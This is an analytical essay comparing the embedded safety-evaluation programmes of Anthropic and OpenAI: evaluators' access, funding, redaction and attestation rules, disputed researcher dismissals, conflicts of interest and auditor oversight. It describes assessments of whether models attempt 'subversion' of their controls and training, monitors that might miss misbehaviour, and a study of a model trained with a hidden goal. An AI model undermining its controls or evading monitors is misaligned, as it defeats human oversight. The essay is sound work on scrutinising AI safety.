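Anthropic announced one embedded evaluator, Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. OpenAI announced four on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Accenture, with Faculty in the lead; talks with METR and other nonprofits about pilots | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
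| Scope | Testing safeguards, and whether models act in line with human values | A separate task for each evaluator, mostly about alignment and monitoring |
| Access | "Comparable to an employee's", as Tom's Guide describes Anthropic's promise: training, staff, and how models are built and deployed | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, chosen for each task |
| Duration | No term reported | Apollo four months; Transluce six weeks; no term reported for METR or Goodfire |
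| Funding | Anthropic pays Accenture; the nonprofits would use their own money | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs; METR normally takes no fee |
| Reporting | Anthropic says no standard exists yet | Transluce's full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Publication | No settled terms reported | Public reports from Apollo and Transluce, with redactions; Goodfire publishes lessons as it goes |

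Anthropic has promised broader access than OpenAI, but the terms of OpenAI's programme are much easier to examine because its evaluators have published many of them. When Anthropic announced the Accenture arrangement, it acknowledged that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. CNBC quotes Anthropic as favouring pooled or government funding in the long run. Accenture also does other business with Anthropic, which could affect its independence. Until Anthropic or Accenture publishes the arrangement's scope and reporting rules, readers can't tell whether Faculty's staff actually get access "comparable to an employee's".

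OpenAI's wording is more cautious than Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. Each evaluator's access to these resources depends on its task.

METR's task is the most specific. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within that run, using checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted by the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey.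 The two have tentatively agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but haven't settled its scope.

Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its staff get access to a few models and their raw reasoning, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documentation, which sets out its argument that a model is safe enough. This is a sensible use of a small team, because a flaw in those tests could affect OpenAI's judgement of every model it runs them on.

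Goodfire will use its own software to examine the inner workings of models during training. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. This may well be worth doing, but it is closer to consulting than to an independent check, so OpenAI probably shouldn't count Goodfire as an assessor in the same sense as the others.

The most surprising restriction, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Studying such models is one of the main reasons to work inside a company, yet the public will learn nothing directly about them from this pilot. The board's Safety and Security Committee will at least receive the unredacted findings, which the ordinary process for pre-release tests does not guarantee. If Transluce finds a serious problem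 in an internal model, the public will have to rely on the committee to act.

In other respects Transluce's terms are a good model. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, but it says this screening is for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company can reasonably screen people who will see its secrets, but a veto over individuals could also be used to keep out an awkward critic.

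### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research has the largest assignment with a published length. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is two person-years, compared with three days for Apollo's test of Astra.

They will investigate "subversion", which is when a model tries to undermine the controls on itself or its successors, including the training meant to align them. OpenAI wants them to assess four claims:

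- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo gets relevant code and data, along with reinforcement learning records that include the rewards and any available reasoning, and it can query checkpoints. This access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because they might be unfavourable.

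Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training encourages and one on the other three claims. Each will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

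A promise not to redact unfavourable findings protects the findings themselves better than the supporting details. Suppose Apollo discovers that a training run rewarded a model for disabling a monitor in 40 tasks. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the task names and reward design, but should not be able to remove the statement that training rewarded the behaviour. Readers would learn of the problem but could not check how serious it was. If the number of tasks also counted as confidential, Apollo might have to write "some tasks", which could mean two or 2,000.

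The terms are still an improvement on the recent past. In the July and August pilot, OpenAI received a full 61-page report, but METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo has the right to explain its limits, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers an essential part of the deal. If a report contains little detail, readers should at least learn why.

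Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo's researchers can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though they may suggest people to authorise. They work on OpenAI's computers and must keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If an employee who isn't authorised approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, Boise State Public Radio reported.

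Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

### When OpenAI declines to attest

In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off one of its monitors for a week because it was slowing down a training run. Apollo would like to report this, since a model could have misbehaved that week without anybody noticing.

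If OpenAI attests to the statement, Apollo can publish it without any confidential details, and readers can be fairly sure it is true. Apollo can also look for the gap in the monitoring records. If the records show seven days with no alerts and no sign that the monitor was running, Apollo has confirmed the finding independently and doesn't need the attestation. In this case, the engineer's main contribution was telling Apollo which week to check.

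It is harder for Apollo to report a finding when OpenAI declines to attest to an employee's statement and Apollo has no record showing whether it is true, perhaps because the records are missing or OpenAI withheld them on security grounds. Apollo could then publish, for example, that OpenAI declined to attest to an employee's statement about the coverage of its monitors, so Apollo can't conclude that OpenAI would have detected subversion throughout the training run.

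A reader would learn that someone at OpenAI had said something relevant to monitoring, that the company wouldn't confirm it, and that one conclusion is weaker as a result. The reader would not learn what the engineer said or why OpenAI declined to confirm it. The engineer may have been wrong about the week, or may have described a plan that nobody carried out. The statement may also be true but reveal a trade secret or embarrass the company.

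Companies have a decent reason to want some control here. Employees misremember, and few engineers know the whole system, so a casual remark is a poor basis for a public accusation. But a company can refuse either to correct a real error or to keep an inconvenient fact quiet. According to Apollo's summary of its terms, OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but the summary attaches no such condition to attestations.

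Readers can still draw a rough inference from enough refusals. Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to 20 true statements, ten flattering and ten awkward. If OpenAI confirms nine of the flattering ones and five of the awkward ones, then five of its six refusals concern awkward statements. A reader told only that OpenAI declined six of 20 requests would be right to suspect that some of the refusals hid bad news, but couldn't tell which ones did or how much they mattered.

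Apollo could make refusals more informative while revealing little of what OpenAI keeps secret. It could publish the number of requests, the claim each one concerns, and whether OpenAI gave a reason. Requiring OpenAI to choose between "this is false", "this is true but confidential" and "we can't establish this" would help even more. The Safety and Security Committee could see the original statement and check that OpenAI's answer was honest.

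### How far this falls short of an employee's access

Transluce, one of the four evaluators, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An ordinary employee can ask a colleague a question without checking whether it is allowed, and learns a great deal from messages that weren't written for auditors.

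The count of two may be too low. OpenAI's announcement promises Transluce access to researchers who can provide context, Apollo's announcement includes the same promise, and Goodfire's staff will work for OpenAI's researchers. But access to a few selected people is very different from being able to walk over to anybody's desk.

Thezvi's more fundamental objection is that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All of them concern models, tests and monitors. The Hugging Face investigation had the same gap. An outside group could complete all four assignments well and still not know whether OpenAI overruled its safety staff before a launch.

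Mother Jones contrasts OpenAI's terms with a standard METR set out in October, under which evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. This is a better test than full equality with staff, because an employee who works on billing can't read everything either. An OpenAI employee who studies alignment could presumably follow evidence from one training run to another, but METR would need a new agreement to do so under its assignment.

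OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that this is a first phase. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't yet on the list and can request statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to whichever of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models matter most for the claims under review. OpenAI also presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

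Giving evaluators broader access carries real risks. CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and a person who has read a company's Slack for four months can't forget it. The conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's announcement are a reasonable response. They also support broader access, since sharing more information is less risky once a company has screened its evaluators and restricted where they work next.

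The scheme therefore falls well short of what Altman promised, though it is too early to say that OpenAI has abandoned it. The clearest sign that OpenAI intends to go further is Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and cover more models. It would also examine how test results affect release decisions, which would partly answer the objection that nobody is examining the company's conduct. The two sides haven't finalised the details.

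The disagreement between Apollo and OpenAI became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. So Apollo knew it was accepting limited access, but it complained that OpenAI interpreted the scope of that access more narrowly than Apollo did.

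Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the talks were still open. According to Infobae, Chen said the evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

The two men may be describing the same access. One large reinforcement learning run contains a great deal of material but is one part of one model's training. The table shows how well Apollo could assess each of OpenAI's claims with access to such a run.

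| Claim | Evidence Apollo needs | What one training run could show |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Rewards, training data and checkpoints from several models | Whether this run encouraged it |
| Demanding tests do not bring it out | Apollo's own experiments, and OpenAI's test results | A partial answer, if Apollo can query the checkpoints |
| Models have not attempted it in internal use | Records of models doing real work at OpenAI | Very little |
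| OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it | Transcripts, monitors and some known bad cases | Whether the monitors work on this run's transcripts |

The claim about internal use is the hardest to support. A single clear example would disprove it, but Apollo could support it only by searching a large share of the records from many models. Nightingale forecasts that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. If the access stays as Meinke describes it, that forecast seems right for the claim about internal use but too pessimistic for the claim about training.

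Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. Apollo could settle much of this by publishing its list of requests with the date and answer for each, as Transluce has said it will do. Chen's objection to a public complaint during negotiations is understandable, but Apollo has few other ways to put pressure on a company that controls all access. Apollo's agreed right to explain the limits on its work would also be less useful if it had to wait four months, when nobody could correct them.

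### The October dismissals

OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October, before it signed with any of the four organisations. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also helped investigate the breach, and was working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable.

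Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). According to KJZZ, Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much with outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any.

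Both men also think these were not the real reasons. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and Balesni believes it dismissed him for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. These are their own inferences, so they are weaker evidence than the men's account of what OpenAI told them, which links the dismissals to evaluators. However, OpenAI gave them nothing in writing that could confirm that account.

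OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which the company's research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said the company forgives good-faith mistakes. OpenAI did not specify the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

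The accounts of why OpenAI fired three safety researchers partly agree. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers agree that they communicated with such organisations. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, they said that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni therefore shared some material, and the question is whether the company's rules allowed it.

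Several facts are still in dispute or unknown:

- whether the information was still confidential after the researchers had edited it
- whether a manager had approved the sharing, or the job implied permission
- what the additional breach was, and whether OpenAI told the three about it
- whether OpenAI treats similar mistakes in the same way when the employee has not criticised the company

METR presumably knows what it received from Korbak, but can't judge whether OpenAI's internal rules let him send it. Neither side has released enough for the public to decide who is right. OpenAI could give the evidence to the Safety and Security Committee and let the committee state whether the evidence supports the stated reason. That would reduce the doubt without publishing anything about its former staff. Balesni has also invited the company to write to the three directly with its specific concerns,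 which would take little effort.

Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, the dismissals can affect what evaluators learn. Balesni said that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, CNBC reported. OpenAI says that open and critical discussion continues every day. Employees who doubt Balesni's account may still become more careful if they don't know what could get them dismissed, and OpenAI has not said publicly what the three dismissed employees did.

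A rough calculation with invented figures shows how fear and approved lists together limit what an evaluator hears. Suppose ten employees know about a problem, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, independently of the others. If the evaluator can talk to all ten, the chance that at least one mentions it is 89%. If OpenAI has authorised only two of them, the chance falls to 36%. If nervousness then halves each person's willingness to speak, it falls to 19%. A good evaluator may still find the problem in the records, but it won't know that it has missed a conversation, so it can't list the omission among its limits.

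The rule about unlisted employees makes this worse. If an unlisted employee approaches Apollo with a concern, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss it properly, and OpenAI may then learn who came forward. Many people would rather say nothing, whatever protection whistleblower law offers.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it has not. METR was among the organisations OpenAI signed with in November, though with a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Balesni also complains about access under the new arrangements. In his last week at the company, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to when Altman had already promised them the same access as an employee. He says nobody had a good answer.

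OpenAI could make it safer for staff to talk to embedded evaluators by adopting a short written rule. The rule would list what employees may share without asking, name someone outside their own management who answers borderline questions within a day, and promise not to fire anyone for answering an evaluator's question in good faith. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which lets employees share confidential information for the review of its four incidents, already covers part of this. With such a rule, an engineer who tells Apollo about a broken monitor would know beforehand that this was allowed, and OpenAI could still fire someone who sends model weights to a friend.

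## Who pays the evaluators, and who checks them?

Developers have the most money to spend on evaluation and the most to lose from a bad result. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose systems they help evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides most of the visible funding. The study covers only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it probably misses some payments.

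### Fees and investors

A developer that pays an evaluator can hire someone else next time. An evaluator with only a handful of possible clients can work out what would please them, so the developer doesn't have to ask for a favorable report. The evaluator may also accept a deadline it would otherwise refuse.

Irregular (2025) announced in September that its annual revenue had reached "millions" and named OpenAI and Anthropic as partners. It gave no breakdown by client, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue it would lose if one of them left. There is no public evidence that fees have changed any of Irregular's findings. The commercial pressure it has acknowledged is a shortage of time.

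Irregular also helps developers build defences against the threats it tests for. This could lead an evaluator to go easy on a safeguard it helped design, or to exaggerate a problem it can sell a solution to.

Irregular said in the same announcement that it had raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Investors' money lets an evaluator build tools before any client pays for them, and perhaps turn down a bad contract. But investors expect growth, which in this market mostly comes from doing more work for developers. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI, whose models Irregular tests. Vals AI, which grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, also announced a $40 million funding round in August.

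*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of a conflict of interest at companies that test models with private questions while doing other business with the models' developers. Scale AI, for example, mainly sells training data but also tests models. A poor score could annoy a customer. The company could also unintentionally sell a developer training data that resembles its own test questions.

### Free access and donations

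METR accepts no fees from AI companies and took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face report. But it depends on developers for unreleased models and free computing, and has disclosed that these "incentivize a cordial relationship" with them, as NPR reported. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free model use for the Hugging Face investigation, equal to 3% of all the contributions METR received in 2024.

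METR could now pay for more of this itself, although donations can't buy access to unreleased models. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years.

Donors can influence what an evaluator studies, and they may have interests of their own. Some critics doubt METR's independence because it has connections to people who work at Anthropic or invest in it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* names David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as one of these critics. METR replies that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. That doesn't rule out money from investors, so it would help to know which of METR's large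 donors own shares in a developer. The critics' case would also be stronger if they could identify a finding that METR softened for Anthropic.

Evaluators who work without a fee may not fully control the text either. Tom's Guide reported that METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR approved the final version.

### Public and pooled money

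Government institutes don't need customers or donors, but ministers can change the institutes' priorities. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At the same time, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A government may therefore be a developer's customer as well as its tester, and may also want the company to open an office in the country. Public money also doesn't guarantee access, as UK AISI found when it couldn't properly test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.

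Another option is for developers to pay into a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. An evaluator could then criticise one developer without losing that developer's fee. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body, and if it also chose who received grants, an evaluator could end up depending on all the developers. A pooled fund needs independent trustees, and contributions that a company can't stop after a bad report.

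### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Nine months later, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

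Accenture therefore earns money by helping companies adopt a product whose safety it is supposed to judge. If its evaluators at Faculty concluded that Claude was unsafe for some common business use, Accenture's consultants would find it harder to sell projects based on Claude. NPR found that neither company's press release on the evaluation mentioned this conflict.

The announced sums don't show how much Anthropic is paying Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity "in this area". Accenture describes the same money more loosely, as investment in AI safety. Even $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so the company could easily afford to lose the evaluation contract. Giving up its wider business of helping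 companies use AI would be much harder.

Anthropic says it funds Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, and because there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. This is a reasonable defence of paying an evaluator in 2026, since Anthropic favours pooled or government money in the long run, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose one with so much other business at stake. Anthropic says it chose Accenture for its understanding of how companies use AI in practice, but that understanding comes from the same business that creates the conflict.

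Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture isn't exclusive. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Accenture may work with other developers and that Anthropic may add other evaluators.

### The open letter

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluation. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, and people from Johns Hopkins and Stanford universities, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. They want every frontier developer to embed evaluators, and they set minimum conditions for the evaluators' finances:

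- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with them.
- It should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

The letter does not rule out ordinary fees, so Anthropic could pay Accenture for evaluation and still meet the conditions. The companies' joint business group is the problem. Accenture could argue that its work with Anthropic is a small part of its revenue, but a dedicated group and 30,000 trained staff are significant by any ordinary reading.

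Some of the Forum's members compete with Accenture for this kind of work and would benefit from a rule that kept large consultancies out, though that doesn't make the rule wrong. The signatories also ask developers to embed several organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. This would be a useful check on Accenture, because if METR examined the same model and disagreed, readers could ask why.

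Publication rights could make the conflict worse. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. It isn't clear which rule applies to Faculty, which had already tested models for leading developers. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new, the evaluator with the closest business ties will also have the least freedom to publish.

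### Dependence without payment

Venkatasubramanian also asked whether clients would stop hiring an auditor after an unfavourable report. A nonprofit evaluator faces a similar risk. If a developer doesn't invite it back, it can't test the next model before release, and its donors may wonder what they are paying for.

The best direct evidence that this matters is METR's admission that, while writing the Hugging Face report, it worried about discouraging future invitations. METR had taken no fee, so a rule against fees would not have prevented that worry. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic of the field, claims that evaluations have ended up helping AI companies. That claim is too sweeping, since METR's report was not good publicity for OpenAI, but evaluators are not necessarily independent just because they are unpaid.

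Developers can also influence evaluators' work through decisions about people. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI's say over assessors' teams and staff contacts. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This restriction is a sensible way to protect trade secrets if it applies to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would make a small evaluator depend on a single company.

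### The trial in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Over two years they applied new rules to 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random, while the others kept the old ones. Under the new rules:

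- Each factory got a randomly assigned auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing better auditors.

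The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones accounted for most of the reduction. The effect is modest but important, because more honest reports would be of little use if the factories didn't pollute less.

The researchers tested the rules together, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from each one. A developer that moved its evaluators' fees into a central pool and changed nothing else should not expect an 80% improvement.

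### What carries over to AI

| | Gujarat | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is audited | Hundreds of factories | A handful of developers |
| Who could do the audit | Many auditors with similar skills | Few evaluators, often with different specialities |
| What they measure | Known pollutants | Capabilities, tendencies and company conduct |
| What counts as too much | Legal limits | Mostly thresholds that developers set themselves |
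| How to repeat a measurement | Return to the same factory | Get the same model version, tools and settings |
| Who receives the report | A regulator with power to punish | Usually the developer |

Paying evaluators from a central fund is the easiest part to copy, because the fund could pay a fixed fee for each evaluation without anyone having to agree on how to measure dangerous behaviour.

Random assignment is harder. If only one organisation has good tests of practical virology, a fund has no one else to assign. In areas with several qualified evaluators, such as cybersecurity, the fund could draw one at random for each major release and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest. With four qualified evaluators, each would expect to get a quarter of the work however harsh its last report was. But this would work only if the developer had to give the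 chosen evaluator proper access, because otherwise it could still punish an evaluator by refusing access.

A repeat check may give a very different result even when both evaluators are honest. Even METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how it counted cheating. UK AISI considers the science too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Paying evaluators for accuracy, as in the second year of the Gujarat trial, would therefore be a bad idea for most AI tests. Nobody knows the true value, so evaluators might report whatever result they expected the checker to get.

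A checker could instead look at questions that have a right answer, such as whether the evaluator completed as many runs as it claimed and reported all the results, including the awkward ones. It could also check whether the environment was closed and whether anybody read the suspicious transcripts.

Another way to check evaluators is to test them on a model with a known fault. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. One exercise with four teams isn't enough to rank evaluators, but a regular series could show who is good at finding problems and how much access they need.

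### How the United States supervises financial auditors

American companies choose and pay their own auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress kept that arrangement but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise the auditors. The PCAOB is a nonprofit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, appoints its members and approves its rules and budget.

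An accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a listed company. The board's inspectors examine a selection of audits from the largest firms every year and from the others at least once every three years. The board can fine a firm, ban an individual or revoke a registration. Most of its funding comes from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, so no single company can punish it by withholding funding.

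American rules also limit the relationship between auditor and client. A committee of independent directors, not the chief executive, hires the auditor. The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. Audit firms can't sell their audit clients certain other services, such as designing financial systems, and SEC rules generally bar them from having direct business relationships with those clients. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would be very hard to reconcile with such a rule if Accenture were Anthropic's financial auditor. It isn't, but the same concern about independence applies. Accenture began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, though it had separated before Enron collapsed.

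Supervision hasn't made financial audits reliably good. PCAOB staff reported significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023. They partly choose audits that look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but they still find many deficiencies after more than 20 years of inspections and with well-established accounting standards. An overseer of AI evaluators would start without that experience or comparable standards.

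### An overseer for AI auditors

AI evaluators have little outside supervision. Several have adopted AEF-1, the voluntary standard, which includes questions about conflicts of interest. It has led to some useful disclosures, such as the fact that SecureBio's test of Astra was shortened. But an evaluator that prefers not to answer the questions can choose not to adopt the standard.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have to approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke the accreditation of a careless or dishonest auditor. They hope a nonprofit could update its standards faster than a government agency would, but it could do so only if the government approved them quickly.

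They also propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialist endorsements, so a small biology group could qualify to test biological risks without showing that it can inspect a data centre. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor.

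Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. These models deserve more prominence than the plan gives them, because accreditation, though it can remove an auditor that behaves badly, does not protect a good auditor from a developer that stops hiring it.

Under the proposal, auditors would automate their procedures where they can and make them reproducible so that others could repeat them. A conclusion would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would also fund independent analysis of audit quality. These ideas are sensible, but none is quite as demanding as the Gujarat checks, in which different people repeated measurements soon after the auditors took them, and auditors knew this could happen. An overseer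 should repeat a random sample of evaluations in the same way, and developers would have to keep the tested versions available for it.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. They know the work well but would also be subject to the new rules, so they shouldn't control the body that accredits them. A compulsory levy on developers, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would be a better way to fund the overseer than voluntary contributions.

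### Large firms and scarce experts

Rules of this kind could leave the field to a few large firms. If accreditation took up the time of two full-time employees, it would barely affect Accenture, which has about 799,000 staff. It would take up more than 4% of staff time at METR, which has fewer than 50 employees, and 40% at a group of five.

DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley reforms to financial auditing. The firms that left were of lower quality on average, and their clients tended to get better audits afterwards. That is encouraging, but AI evaluation doesn't have 600 firms to lose. If the only group with a good test for some biological risk stopped evaluating, developers might have nobody to replace it.

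A conflict-of-interest rule that banned evaluators from doing other business with developers would hardly affect METR, but could exclude Accenture and other big consultancies. Combined with the paperwork that smaller evaluators struggle with, such a rule might leave very few evaluators of any size. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

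The shortage of people is probably a bigger obstacle than the shortage of firms. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. A two-year cooling-off period for everyone who leaves a developer would therefore keep out many of the people best able to spot a problem. A narrower rule would have most of the same benefits. Under it, someone who leaves OpenAI could evaluate Google's models the next month, after selling any shares in AI companies, but would have to wait before evaluating OpenAI's.

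Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors lacking some of the necessary skills could subcontract or form consortia. A larger organisation could handle accreditation and security while a small specialist ran the tests. This would keep scarce experts in the field but add another layer of contracting, so the specialist should have the right to send its findings directly to the developer's board and to the overseer.

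Rules can also be phased in. Every evaluator, even a group of five, can publish a page listing its funders, its other business with developers and any staff who own shares in them. A fund could start paying fixed fees before an accreditation system exists. Full inspections could start with the evaluators whose results developers use to justify a release, and the overseer could pay smaller evaluators for the time an inspection takes.

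## What do laws and public agreements require?

No US law now in force requires a frontier AI developer to let an outsider audit it. Illinois will be the first state to require this, starting in 2028. The European Union already requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and its Code of Practice calls for outsiders to do some of that work, but signing the Code is voluntary. Most outside testing therefore still depends on contracts and goodwill.

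| Rule and start date | Must outsiders evaluate? | Access | Who receives the report | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
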